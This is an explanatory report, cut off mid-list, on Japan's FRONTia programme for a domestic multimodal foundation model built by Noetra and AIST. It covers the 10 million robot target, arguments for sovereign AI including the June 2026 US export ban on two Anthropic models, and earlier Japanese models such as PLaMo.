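# Japan's 2026 plan for a domestic AI foundation model

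## What Japan announced in the summer of 2026

FRONTia is the Japanese government's five-year programme to develop a domestic foundation model, a large artificial intelligence (AI) model that other developers can adapt to many uses. This one is mostly for robots and industry. The programme runs from fiscal 2026 through fiscal 2030, which ends in March 2031. Noetra, a new company with 44 investors, builds the model, and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) leads the supporting research. According to press reports, public funding is about 1 trillion yen (some 6 billion US dollars).

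The government announced its choice of Noetra and AIST at a press conference on 30 June 2026, where it also presented a target of about 10 million AI-equipped robots in Japan by 2040. The model and the robots are separate goals with separate deadlines, although news coverage often merged them into a single plan. Getting from the model to the robots requires several other pieces of work.

### From the first reports to the launch

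The first reports came in December 2025. Citing one unnamed source, Çelebi (2025) wrote in *Japan's $6 billion bet on domestic foundational AI* that the government would give roughly 1 trillion yen over five years to a company that about ten firms, including SoftBank, planned to set up. The article said the firms wanted to build the largest foundation model in Japan but did not mention robots.

By March 2026, the project's title included AI robots and physical AI. The New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO), a public research funder under the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), opened a call for proposals on 24 March and closed it at noon on 22 April. *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」の公募要領* (2026), NEDO's guidelines for applicants, ruled out bids for only part of the work. Every proposal had to cover general abilities such as reasoning and following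 instructions; the handling of images, video, sound and spatial information; and the extension of the model to robots and factories. It also had to cover both the Development Track, which builds and supplies the model, and the Exploratory Track, which is for research. NEDO planned a review by outside experts in late May, a decision in late June and a contract in late August.

The project leaders were chosen on schedule. METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026) records the industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, telling reporters on 30 June that Noetra and AIST had "just been selected as project leaders". NEDO's list of successful applicants, *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」実施予定先一覧*, has a single entry, under Noetra's earlier name, which translates as Japan AI Foundation Model Development. *Japan to Provide Aid for Domestic AI Development Project* (Jiji Press, 2026)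 reports that the partners plan to release a first model as early as fiscal 2026 and an improved one every year after that.

Akazawa had opened the same item of the press conference with the robot target, and the wire reports of 1 July covered the target and the AI model together. CNA ran the story from the news agency AFP as *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026). Four days later, *Noetra powers Japan's ambitious march toward a robot workforce* (Udinmwen, 2026) presented the robots as Noetra's own, and also carried the headline "Japan reveals new Noetra plan to flood the country with 10 million robots".

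On 16 July the government launched FRONTia at an event in Tokyo. The official account is the *Event Report* (2026) from GENIAC, the METI and NEDO programme that has supported Japanese AI developers since February 2024. In a video message, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi described the foundation model as the first step towards 80 trillion yen of public and private investment in physical AI and semiconductors by fiscal 2040. Jensen Huang, the head of the American chip company NVIDIA, whose processors Noetra plans to use, said that Japan "should not outsource its national intellectual capital". Yutaka Matsuo, the University of Tokyo professor who chairs the government's expert committee on AI strategy, said Japan had made steady progress but still had difficulty competing with the most advanced models.

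Noetra and its four core members, SoftBank Corp., Sony Group, NEC and Honda, issued a joint statement at the launch. The statement, published by Honda as *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model*, sets out plans for three models in sequence. The first is for language and reasoning, with work in phases from fiscal 2026. The second, due by fiscal 2028, would also handle images, video and audio, and the third, due by fiscal 2030, would understand physical space. In *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan*, Stan (2026) reported on 22 July that Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, who left SoftBank for the job, calls the company a "last chance" for the country.

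Four bodies share the work. METI sets the policy and budget and convenes a governing board that guides the programme's goals. NEDO commissions and supervises the project, and each year a panel of outside experts helps it decide whether to continue. The founding document, NEDO's *「AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業」基本計画* (basic plan), sets out this arrangement. Noetra builds the models and supplies them to users. AIST studies theory, components and model designs with institutes in Japan and abroad, including some in the United States, Canada, France and the United Kingdom.

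### What kind of model this is

Most industrial robots cannot pick a bracket out of a bin of mixed metal parts if nobody has programmed them to handle its shape. An engineer teaches the robot a set of motions in advance, and the robot repeats them. The Cabinet Secretariat's *ＡＩロボティクス戦略* (AI Robotics Strategy, 2026) credits this method with high precision and reliability. The method works as long as each part lies where the engineer expected it. A new bracket requires new programming and often new fixtures to hold it.

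Physical AI is AI that perceives and acts in the physical world, so it could handle the new bracket. Slides by the Cabinet Office (2026) describe a shift in emphasis from having robots memorise actions to having them understand the world. The arm's software must first recognise the bracket and work out its orientation, then plan where to grip it and what to move out of the way, and finally turn the plan into motion. A faster control system then drives the motors and stops them if something goes wrong.

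A foundation model can supply much of the recognition and planning. Its developer trains it on very broad data with no single job in mind, and others adapt it afterwards. The model is a long list of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training starts from more or less random values and changes them in small steps so that the model's predictions fit the data better. The final values are called weights, and they contain whatever the model has learned about brackets, such as that steel is heavy or that a flat edge gives a good grip.

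Control over a model therefore depends largely on who has the file of weights. A factory that has the file can run the model on its own computers and train it further on pictures of its own parts. Otherwise, it has to send those pictures to the company that holds the weights, and depends on that company's prices and terms. The developer of an open-weight model lets others download the file, though the training data and code may stay secret. NEDO's *AIロボット・フィジカルAIを見据えたマルチモーダル基盤モデル開発事業*, a one-page summary of the winning proposal, promises to release the weights within Japan, which is narrower than a worldwide release.

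Noetra's model should also be multimodal, meaning that it can take in several kinds of data together, such as a camera image and a typed instruction. A model trained on text alone might explain how people usually grip a bracket, but it could not find one in the bin. NEDO also wants the model to reason about physical properties by the end of the programme. That requires a world model, which represents a scene and predicts how it will change, for instance whether the other parts will slide when the arm pulls the bracket free.

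Developers usually give a model's size as its number of parameters, and many recent models have two such numbers. A dense model uses every parameter to process every token, a small unit of text or image input. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain parallel blocks called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few of them for each token. The model's total parameters are all the numbers in its file, and its active parameters are those used to process any one token.

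Take an invented model whose shared parts hold 10 billion parameters and which has 64 experts of 5 billion each (adding up each expert's share across the layers):

- Total parameters: 10 + (64 × 5) = 330 billion.
- Active parameters, if the router selects two experts: 10 + (2 × 5) = 20 billion.

As a rule of thumb, a model needs about two arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token. That makes 40 billion operations here, against 660 billion for a dense model with the same total. Training costs also follow the active number, at roughly six operations per active parameter for each token of training data. Memory is another matter. The next token may go to different experts, so the computer normally keeps all 330 billion parameters at hand, which takes about 660 gigabytes at two bytes each. For the factory with the robot arm, the total says how large a machine it must buy or rent,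 and the active number says more about how fast and cheaply that machine will answer. (The experts are not specialists in the ordinary sense. Training settles how they divide the work, and there is unlikely to be one for brackets.)

### The 10 million robots

The robot target comes from the AI Robotics Strategy, which a council of officials from several ministries adopted on 26 March 2026 and revised on 27 May. The revised strategy aims to introduce AI robots in Japan on the scale of 10 million by 2040. That figure seems to have been added in the revision. The Cabinet Secretariat's earlier overview, *AIロボティクス戦略*, sets a goal of early adoption without a figure, and the goals in METI's slides from 30 April, *AIロボティクス戦略とロードマップについて* (2026), have none either. The slides list 16 fields of use, to which the council added medicine and a joint field for restaurants and food manufacturing, making 18.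 The Cabinet Secretariat's minutes, *【議事要旨】第３回 AIロボティクスに関する関係府省連絡会議* (2026), show that the council approved the revision in a half-hour meeting and left the final wording to its chair.

The date and the count are both slightly ambiguous. The date is 2040 in the strategy, but fiscal 2040, which runs to March 2041, in METI's presentation at the July launch. The strategy's main text also refers to introducing robots, which could mean 10 million delivered in total by that date or 10 million in use at that point.

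The strategy is clearer about which machines it covers. It focuses on multi-purpose robots that move around, or that combine movement with handling objects, and leaves self-driving cars and drones to other policies. It prioritises eight kinds of task, including inspection, carrying goods, cleaning, palletising, welding and simple handling, so a robot arm that moves sturdy brackets could be an early use. Fine work with fingers is a longer-term aim because the technology is more difficult and expensive.

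The ministries have reason to be cautious about their number. The strategy acknowledges that Japan's earlier robot plans, in 2015 and 2019, led to trials and first users but less mass adoption than the government had hoped. Too few customers wanted the robots for manufacturers to produce them in volume, which kept prices high and, in turn, limited demand. The new strategy tries to change this by supporting buyers and manufacturers together, including through public purchases for disaster response, construction and defence.

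Noetra's model has an indirect role in this plan. The Cabinet Secretariat's *AIロボティクス戦略に基づく主要政策パッケージ*, a one-page list of measures, puts the domestic model under supply and the 10 million robots under demand. Another kind of model, the robot foundation model, links the two by turning what a robot senses into actions. A large general model may be too slow or need too much power to run on the robot arm itself, so the strategy expects developers to use distillation, training a smaller model to reproduce the useful outputs of a larger one. NEDO also wants the large model to produce synthetic data, artificial training examples such as a thousand pictures of brackets in different positions. Robots at work would send back recordings that developers could use to improve the models.

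The AI Robot Association (AIRoA), an industry body, is developing a separate robot foundation model with NEDO money. Under the strategy, a test version is due out as open source around June 2027, so robot makers need not wait for Noetra's final model, which is due in March 2031. A version of the robot model that draws on Noetra's work should follow "as early as possible", but no date is given.

The strategy's main text does not require any share of the 10 million robots to run on software derived from Noetra's model. Even if Noetra delivers a good model, the robots could sell poorly because of cost or slow safety certification. Japan could also reach the 10 million target with robots running American or Chinese models, but that would defeat much of the purpose of FRONTia.

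### Why it is not a Japanese ChatGPT

FRONTia's main product is a set of weights for other developers, unlike ChatGPT, which is a finished service that OpenAI runs for the public. NEDO's interim goal, for March 2029, is a multimodal model that can generate training data for companies' own models and for smaller, more efficient ones. The final goal is a foundation for companies' models in physical AI. At the June press conference, a reporter asked whether buyers might see a purely Japanese model as less competitive than American or Chinese ones. Akazawa did not mention a chat service in his answer, but said that AI developers and users in Japan would receive the model widely and that some of them might use it to do business overseas.

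The confusion has some basis, though, because Noetra's first model is to be a language and reasoning model with a strong command of Japanese, and a Japanese firm could put a chat window on top of it. The company describes the model as a core for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user. At a February briefing recorded in NEDO's *公募説明会* (2026), officials said they would start with a model that has the same basic performance as the open models Japanese companies commonly use. Robots, factory control and self-driving come after that. Noetra will therefore compete first with free models that those companies can already download.

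## Why Japan wants a model of its own

Japanese manufacturers can already download a capable foreign model for free and adapt it to their own machines, so the government has to justify paying for a domestic one. Officials want a supply that no foreign government can cut off and a safe place for industrial data. They also want to pay less to foreign technology companies, use less electricity, and keep the skill of building large models in Japan. These reasons appear in NEDO's basic plan of March 2026, its one-page project summary of June, and the Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* of 14 July 2026.

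These aims are all reasonable, but only some require Japan to train its own model. It could achieve the others at much lower cost by using Japanese data centres or foreign open-weight models.

### Continuity of supply

Noetra's president, Hironobu Tamba, warns that if an AI controls a production line and a change in foreign law suddenly restricts the AI's use, "the factory's lines could be shut down", according to Asia Times' report on Noetra's selection. NEDO's June summary also lists doubts about continued supply among the drawbacks of building specialised Japanese models on top of foreign ones.

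The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Japanese industry will come to depend on AI models for work that it cannot easily do without.
2. Foreign companies control the best models, and their governments can order them to stop supplying Japan.
3. Japan could not build a replacement quickly after such an order.
4. Japan should therefore have its own model ready in advance.

Most factories do not yet depend on foreign AI models. Today's pre-programmed robots would keep working if access were cut off. A newer robot that uses a foundation model to pick mixed brackets out of a bin would stop if it had to send every camera image to a server in California, but not if the factory held the model's weights and ran them on its own computer. Tamba's warning therefore applies to models that a foreign company runs as a service, which is how the leading American developers sell their best ones.

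### The withdrawal of June 2026

Anthropic, one of those developers, released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026 (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*). Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from using them. *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026) reported that the order covered all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic believed that officials had acted after learning how to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get past its safeguards, according to *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models, including Mythos* (The Business Times, 2026). The company complied but disputed the reasoning.

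Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones quickly and on a large scale, so it switched both models off for every customer. Its other models, including Opus and Sonnet, kept running. The US government relaxed the order on 26 June to let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again. These details come from a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *美國禁令引 Anthropic 模型停用潮 企業憂 AI 依賴恐中斷* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to the South Korean outlet iNews24's *앤트로픽 "美 정부, 미토스 수출통제 철회"* (2026). The interruption had lasted 19 days.

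Users in Japan lost access to the two models along with everyone else. The finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, asked the United States for an explanation, according to *Japón pide explicaciones a EE.UU. por restricciones de uso de la IA* (2026), an EFE report published by ABC Color. The practical damage was probably small. Customers had had the models for only three days, too little time to build much work around them, and they could switch to Anthropic's older models or another company's.

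The order does, however, show that storing data in Japan, a common precaution, does not guarantee access to a foreign model. On 22 June, during the withdrawal, *日本八大金融集團攜手Anthropic Claude AI進軍金融業 安全可信成最大競爭優勢* (吳, 2026) reported that eight Japanese financial institutions, among them Sumitomo Mitsui Financial Group and Meiji Yasuda Life, would adopt Anthropic's Claude models through NEC. NEC, a core member of Noetra, is to provide data centres in Japan so that the service meets Japanese rules on financial data. But the Commerce Department based its order on the user's nationality, so a Japanese bank would have lost Fable 5 wherever the servers were.

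Some of these institutions also spread their risk by using several suppliers. Sumitomo Mitsui, for example, has worked with OpenAI since 2024. But two American suppliers are both subject to the same government's decisions. Japan Herald's *OpenAI restricts new AI model after Trump review* describes OpenAI limiting its newest model that June after a government cybersecurity review. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, treats the result as licensing in practice.

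Constantin (2026) reported in *Asian AI startups launch Mythos-like models as Anthropic's export ban drags on* that the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI was offering an alternative to the blocked models. Its product, Fugu, divides each task among several existing language models and combines their work, according to Asia Times. Customers who use Fugu no longer depend on a single vendor, but the product still needs other companies' models to work.

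The withdrawal had no part in creating FRONTia, since NEDO had already finished its basic plan in March and closed the call for proposals in April. But it confirms the premise about foreign governments by showing that Washington can cut off Japanese users overnight, without singling out Japan or having any quarrel with Tokyo. 商傳媒 also reports the view of Hamilton Mann, who chairs the Artificial Integrity Institute, that this differs from ordinary export control. When a government bans sales of a certain chip, buyers know in advance what they cannot have. Here the government took away a product after customers had begun to use it, and the harm is greater the longer they have relied on it.

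The case gives weaker support to the conclusion that Japan needs Noetra's model. Anthropic calls Mythos 5 its strongest model for cybersecurity. Noetra's first model is meant to match the open models that Japanese companies commonly use, so it would have been of little help to a bank that had lost Mythos 5. Japanese banks also continued to use American suppliers afterwards. In August, *Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense* (Amari, 2026) reported that they were working with Google and Anthropic to deploy frontier models, the most capable available, against cyberattacks.

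The continuity argument makes most sense as a case for insurance, and NEDO comes close to describing it that way. NEDO writes in its basic plan that foreign governments, by applying their trade controls beyond their own borders, could largely decide whether a market for a general-purpose Japanese model exists. A Japanese model may find few customers while foreign models remain available. If access to those models were cut off, demand would appear at once, but it would be too late to start training a replacement. A private company could not easily survive on such uncertain demand, and NEDO doubts that one could pay for enough processors on its own. NEDO cites both problems as reasons to commission the work with public money. The insurance is worth having only if the Japanese model is good enough to take over the work of the foreign ones.

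### Protection of field data

Field data is the record of how people and machines do a job, such as the force a worker uses to fit a part or camera footage of a warehouse aisle. The industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, named elderly care, disaster response, manufacturing and the decommissioning of the Fukushima No. 1 nuclear plant as areas where Japan has built up such data, according to Asia Times. Officials see this data as one of the few AI resources in which Japan is ahead.

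NEDO argues that because physical AI will have to take in this data, and Japan must protect the data while using it, the country needs a domestic model it can use without worry. In the AI Basic Plan, the Cabinet Office warns that trade secrets could leak overseas, and Tamba warns that a company's confidential information could be sent abroad unintentionally.

A company can protect its data without using a model trained in Japan. If a factory wants its robot to find brackets without letting outsiders see its parts, its privacy depends on which computer processes the robot's pictures, who keeps copies, and which courts can demand them. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American courts can order an American supplier to hand over data even if its servers are in Osaka. If the factory runs the model on its own machine, no supplier receives the pictures, whether the model came from Tokyo, Paris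 or Hangzhou.

A model trained on data from many factories could be better than one trained on data from a single factory, but somebody has to collect that data. A Japanese car maker might well refuse to give its welding records to a foreign developer that also serves its competitors, but it might accept a Japanese custodian under Japanese law. This is an advantage for a domestic developer. However, the car maker's Japanese competitors may be among Noetra's investors or customers, and Noetra still has to work out how companies can contribute data without exposing their secrets. Models can also reproduce pieces of their training data, so releasing the weights risks exposing what companies contributed.

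The argument supports local computers for everyday use and a trusted Japanese body to hold pooled data. That body may also need to train the base model from scratch, depending on a technical question about physical data, discussed below.

### The digital deficit

Japan pays foreigners more for digital services than it earns from them, a gap known as the digital deficit. NEDO argues that specialised Japanese models built on foreign ones will widen the gap, because AI use will grow and much of the spending will go to the foreign models' owners. It reasons that a domestic model would keep some of that money in Japan.

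The balance-of-payments statistics don't report Japan's "digital deficit" directly, so economists combine several lines, usually computer and information services, copyright fees (which include software licences), and a group of consulting services that includes online advertising. The total covers subscriptions to Claude, but also cloud storage, streamed films and search advertisements, so it is a poor measure of spending on AI models.

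METI reports no separate total for the digital deficit in its review of the 2025 current account. The nearest official figure is the deficit on all services, which was 3.44 trillion yen in 2025. Japan received 36.82 trillion yen for services and paid 40.26 trillion. That balance includes shipping and tourism, and foreign visitors helped produce a record travel surplus of 6.67 trillion yen, which offset much of the deficit of about 10.1 trillion yen on all other services. Digital purchases are part of that larger deficit, and payments for copyright fees reached their highest level since at least 1996.

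The trend in Japan's digital deficit has recently become less alarming. Shotaro Kugo of the Institute for International Monetary Affairs, a Tokyo research body, reports in *国際収支統計が映す近年の日本経済の特徴* (Kugo, 2026) that the deficit grew markedly in the early 2020s but that its growth has since paused, partly because Japan's receipts from communications, computer and information services have risen. Despite this deficit, Japan's overall current account showed a record surplus of 32.2 trillion yen in 2025, mainly because of earnings on investments abroad.

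Public funding of about 1 trillion yen over five years averages roughly 200 billion yen a year. If Noetra's model replaced foreign services worth that much every year, it would be a considerable commercial success, but Japan's payments abroad for services would fall by about half a per cent. Some of the programme's money will also go abroad to pay for NVIDIA processors.

The argument also leaves out free foreign open-weight models, which could replace the same paid services. If the factory paid an American company 10 million yen a year to analyse its bracket pictures, it could end that payment by running either Noetra's model or a free foreign one on its own computers. A domestic model would reduce the deficit more if Japanese companies used it to sell products overseas, but that depends on how good the products are. On the figures available, the digital deficit is a weak reason to build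 a model.

### Energy efficiency

Energy is a prominent concern in NEDO's basic plan. Japan produces little of its own energy, so NEDO considers low-power AI more urgent there than in other countries. It argues that if Japanese developers keep building on foreign models, other countries' business strategies, industries and energy supplies may determine how efficient Japanese AI can be. NEDO therefore concludes that Japan should develop an efficient model itself. It links this to GX, or green transformation, the government's policy of cutting carbon emissions while supporting industry.

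The claim about design has some merit. Whoever trains a model chooses its number of active parameters, which largely determines how much computing each answer needs. A company that downloads the finished model cannot change that choice. An American developer with access to cheap natural gas might accept a model that needs more computing, and therefore more electricity, than a Japanese factory would like.

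Someone who downloads a foreign model can still reduce its power use by storing the weights at lower precision, which also saves memory, or by distilling the model into a smaller one. They can also choose the most efficient of many foreign models. Foreign developers have their own reasons to save electricity, since they pay for it every time a customer asks a question. Training another large model in Japan also uses electricity before the model can save any.

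NEDO also gives efficiency little weight in its tests. The basic plan lists existing benchmarks of knowledge, logical reasoning and multimodal reasoning, but sets no figure for energy per task. Energy savings appear later in the plan, as a hoped-for result in factories that adopt the models. The energy argument for the programme would be much more convincing if the model were required to do a given job within a stated amount of electricity. Without that requirement, energy efficiency is a possible benefit of the programme but hardly a reason to choose it over the alternatives.

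### Keeping the skill to build models

The last official reason is that Japan needs people who can develop generative AI. NEDO says the country must secure and strengthen this ability as competition grows. In the AI Basic Plan, the Cabinet Office specifies two kinds of ability, pre-training and post-training. Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from very broad data. Post-training then shapes the model to follow instructions and do particular jobs.

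The argument assumes that engineers learn to train large models mainly by training them, and that Japan could not quickly rebuild or buy the skill once lost. If both are true, somebody in Japan has to keep training large models, even in years when foreign ones are better and cheaper. Governments make similar arguments for keeping shipyards or rocket programmes.

Much of this seems right. A team that adapts a foreign open-weight model, even a very good one, learns a good deal about post-training but very little about pre-training. It never has to decide what mixture of data to use, or find out why a training run on thousands of processors has suddenly gone wrong. Published papers help, but they leave out many of the failures.

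Still, paying for a large training run does not guarantee that Japan keeps what its engineers learn. They can leave for better-paid jobs abroad, and if one company builds the models, most of the practical knowledge may stay inside it. NEDO says the partners will share findings and papers quickly. Its basic plan also warns that research confined to domestic companies could reach its limits, and calls for work with partners abroad. Japan already has some experience, since Preferred Networks, a Tokyo company, trains its own language model. The skill argument therefore supports regular, well-funded training runs in Japan, with open reporting of what went wrong. It does not by itself settle how large the runs should be or whether one company should do them.

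### The case for a foreign open-weight model

The best alternative to FRONTia is for Japan to copy the strongest foreign open-weight models to Japanese servers and spend its money on adapting them. No foreign company could switch off a model already held in a Japanese data centre, and no data would need to go abroad. The government could then put most of the 1 trillion yen into robots, field data and training for the people who will use them. The Japan News' *Japan to develop domestic AI model with government support* (2025) reported that a growing number of Japanese firms were already using American and Chinese models as a base.

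NEDO's own design supports this objection. Noetra is to release its model's weights so that Japanese users can run the model themselves. If holding the weights is what makes Noetra's model secure, holding a foreign model's weights gives much the same security at first. The models may differ in how secure they remain over time, and they differ in what users can find out about them.

| Question | Foreign model run as a service | Foreign open-weight model on Japanese servers | Noetra's planned model |
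|---|---|---|---|
| Can a foreign order stop the version in use? | Yes | Not remotely | Not remotely, once users hold the weights |
| Does field data go to the developer? | Usually | No | No, if users run it themselves |
| Who decides whether a better version follows? | A foreign company, within its government's rules | A foreign company, within its government's rules | Noetra and NEDO, up to March 2031 |
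| Do engineers in Japan learn pre-training from it? | No | No | Yes |

Defenders of a domestic model can reply first that the file will not improve. The bracket-picking robot will work as well next year as it does now, but competitors may have something better by then. A foreign developer can decide to keep its next model private, and its government can forbid publication. This is a serious concern for competitiveness over five or ten years, but the decline would be slow, unlike the sudden stoppage in Tamba's example. Japan would have time to react and could switch to another developer's open model, as long as someone kept releasing good ones.

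Licences are a smaller concern. A developer that lets anyone download its model's weights may still forbid certain uses or ask large companies to pay, and may tighten the terms for the next version. Japanese companies can limit this risk by choosing models with permissive licences and keeping copies of the terms. Noetra's model will have licence terms too, but the Japanese government can influence them.

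In 2025, according to The Japan News, officials worried that nobody outside the companies that made foreign models knew what those models had been trained on. Itsunori Onodera, then the policy chief of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), had asked China's DeepSeek whether the Senkaku Islands were Japanese territory. The islands are in Okinawa Prefecture, but China claims them, and DeepSeek's answer described them as "an inherent territory of China". Post-training in Japan can correct a known fault like this one, but faults that nobody has thought to test for are much harder to find. In a model that controls machinery, such a fault could injure someone.

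How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. For a ministry or the armed forces, an opaque model from a rival power may be unacceptable however well it performs. A factory that uses a model to help a robot pick up parts has less reason to care how the model answers questions about the East China Sea, and can test the robot's grip directly. Japanese origin would not solve the problem on its own. Users would still need to know what training data Noetra used and to test its model just as carefully.

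For a programme about robots, the most important reason to build a new model is that existing ones lack physical data. Developers can collect enormous amounts of text and pictures from the internet, but very little of this material records weight, friction or the feel of a part sliding into place. A foreign model may therefore be a poor starting point for physical AI, and Japanese workplaces have some of the missing data.

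That is a strong argument for collecting the data, but it supports building a Japanese base model only if adding the data afterwards does not work well. If a developer can train a foreign open-weight model further on Japanese factory recordings and get nearly all the benefit, pre-training from scratch would be an unnecessary expense. If a model understands physical space properly only when its developer chose the architecture and data for that purpose from the start, Noetra would have a good reason to build its own. Comparing the two approaches on the same robot tasks, with the same field data, could largely settle this and would cost far less than the full programme.

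Keeping pre-training skills is the strongest of the five official reasons for a domestic model when the alternative is running a free foreign model in Japan. Continuity is a narrower reason, as protection in case foreign developers stop releasing good weights. Protecting field data is a reason to have a Japanese custodian, but it is a reason to build a Japanese base model only if the physical data has to be included early in training. The digital deficit and energy efficiency add little to the case. Concern about a model's origin was prominent in 2025 and hardly appears in NEDO's plan, but it remains a strong reason for government and defence.

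### How much has to be Japanese

In *AI White Paper 2.0* (Liberal Democratic Party, 2026), Japan's ruling party had already called a sovereign AI policy "strategically insufficient" if it amounted only to owning a domestic general-purpose model. The paper also criticises "Made-in-Japan Fundamentalism", the attempt to produce every layer of the technology at home, from chips to applications. The party published the paper on 19 May as part of a policy package called Digital Nippon 2026, according to MLex's *Japan's ruling party proposes stronger AI oversight while promoting innovation* (2026).

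The LDP prefers the term "AI sovereignty", meaning the power to choose suppliers, replace them and keep operating if one disappears. The party says Japan should secure this power most firmly in defence, critical infrastructure, public administration and frontier research, and elsewhere use the world's best technology, whoever makes it. News On Japan's *AI Sovereignty Key to Japan's Future Strategy* describes this as a middle course and credits Akihisa Shiozaki, a member of the lower house, with a central role in compiling the proposals.

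The party also suggests discouraging a cut-off by making Japan indispensable to the countries that might impose one. By its figures, Japanese companies hold 53 per cent of the world market for silicon wafers and 78 per cent for photoresist, a light-sensitive coating used in making chips. An American government that wants AI chips therefore has some reason to stay on good terms with Japan. This leverage does not depend on Noetra. It also has limits, since the order of June 2026 applied to foreigners in general and Japan's market shares did not prevent it.

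Even so, the LDP backs the METI project that became FRONTia, and wants more from it than NEDO has promised. In its white paper, the party says METI should establish a foundation for AI agents by 2027 that matches the top models in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. By 2029, that foundation should be moving towards real-world tasks, including specialised professional work. NEDO's basic plan has no such target for 2027, and its officials talked in February about starting at the level of commonly used open models. The white paper is a party's advice to the government and does not bind Noetra, but it could lead politicians to expect a model that nobody has agreed to deliver.

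In July the government adopted much of the party's language. In the AI Basic Plan, the Cabinet Office calls for "open" AI sovereignty and warns against excessive dependence on any one country or company. Its main remedy is to coordinate several models so that work can continue if one fails. GENAI, the government AI system being rolled out to 180,000 civil servants, is supposed to work this way. The plan also includes open-weight models and a domestic multimodal model for field data and energy-efficient physical AI. Together, these measures make Noetra's model one option among several. The plan also urges organisations to use frontier AI to find weaknesses in their computer systems, which for now largely means using American models.

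By November the argument had moved further towards national security. *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that the government intends to declare that Japan aims to become a leading AI nation after the United States and China. The government plans to include the goal in its three main national security documents, which are due to be revised by the end of 2026. On 25 November it showed an outline of the economic security sections to the LDP, which broadly approved it. The outline calls for less reliance on other countries for AI and for intensive investment in automated driving and physical AI. The report gives no measure for the ranking. Japan could come third by its number of working robots or its investment even if Noetra failed, but coming third by the quality of its models would require Noetra to succeed.

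## The Japanese language models that came before

Before Noetra, at least five Japanese developers had trained language models of 100 billion parameters or more from scratch, without starting from another company's weights. They are Preferred Networks, Stockmark, SoftBank's subsidiary SB Intuitions, the National Institute of Informatics (NII) and the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT). Most of these models work mainly with text, and the public grants behind them were tiny compared with FRONTia's budget.

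### What GENIAC pays for

Many of these models received public money through GENIAC (Generative AI Accelerator Challenge). METI justified the program in slides from September 2024, saying that Japan had start-ups able and willing to train foundation models, but that they could not get enough processors or data. GENIAC pays part of a developer's computing bill for about six months. It also supports data collection and holds events where developers share what they have learned.

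| Round | Development period | Smaller firms receive | Large firms receive | Main costs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February to August 2024 | A fixed grant, or two-thirds in an extra call | Half | Computing from Google or Microsoft |
| 2 | October 2024 to April 2025 | Two-thirds | Half | Computing from any provider, data preparation |
| 3 | August 2025 to March 2026 | Two-thirds | Half | As in round 2 |
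| 4 | July 2026 to January 2027 (planned) | Two-thirds | Half | Computing and data preparation, plus other costs for smaller firms |

METI's funding was modest. The ministry had 29 billion yen for AI development in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2023. It set aside 8.45 billion yen for the first round and 1 billion yen for the extra call, which together supported ten developers. The first three rounds supported 53 projects, according to METI's slides from November 2025, and the fourth added 16 (*Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models*, 2026).

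Six months is a short time to train a large model, so METI's 2026 terms let a developer request up to a year if it trains from scratch and also tests the model with a customer. Recipients must publish what they learned but can keep the weights, code and data private. In the fourth round, METI also requires them to find their own processors and bars them from renting any from national universities or public research institutes.

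The kinds of model have changed considerably. METI describes the first round as a way to build developers' basic capabilities, and that round's showcase result was a 100-billion-parameter language model. NEDO lists 20 projects in the second round. Turing planned a model of more than 30 billion parameters for self-driving cars, while Humanome Lab planned one of only 300 million to predict which genes are active in a cell. SyntheticGestalt wanted to train on the three-dimensional structures of up to 10 billion chemical compounds.

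By the fourth round, general language models had almost disappeared. In its July 2026 list, METI classes only one of the 16 projects under language, and that is Sakana AI's low-cost adaptation of an open model. The others include a model that predicts bleeding during surgery a few seconds ahead, one for self-driving taxis, and one that searches second-hand goods on the online marketplace Mercari. Preferred Networks, which had built the showcase language model, won its latest award for a model that predicts the properties of materials.

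GENIAC gave Japan a wide range of specialised models and a group of engineers who had trained them. It did not keep paying for larger and larger general models, the job METI has now given to Noetra.

### PLaMo

Preferred Networks' PLaMo is the best documented of the Japanese model lines, and it shows both what the grants achieved and how quickly the results became outdated. Preferred Elements, a subsidiary, developed the first large version through a project in fiscal 2023 and 2024. According to NEDO's *100B/1Tパラメータからなる大規模マルチモーダル基盤モデルの構築*, the company was to build a 100-billion-parameter model for text, images and sound, and to test the pre-training of a 1-trillion-parameter language model.

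The 100-billion-parameter model scored higher than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B on Jaster, a set of Japanese tests. GENIAC's version of Jaster covers six kinds of task, including reading comprehension and mathematical reasoning. The result was impressive for a small company in 2024. However, most Jaster questions have short answers, so it barely tests long chains of reasoning or work as an agent. The foreign models are also several generations old now.

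The trillion-parameter part was a trial, and it did not lead to a public model. NEDO lists the weights of the 100-billion-parameter model among the project's published results, but for the larger model it lists only know-how. Preferred Networks may have learned a lot about running a training job of that size, but it has not shown that it could finish one and get a better model.

Preferred Networks then went in the opposite direction. In the second GENIAC round it set out to make a smaller model as good as its large one, in four steps:

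1. Use existing language models to write high-quality training text, because good Japanese text is scarce.
2. Train a small model, then use its weights as the starting values for a larger one, which saves computing.
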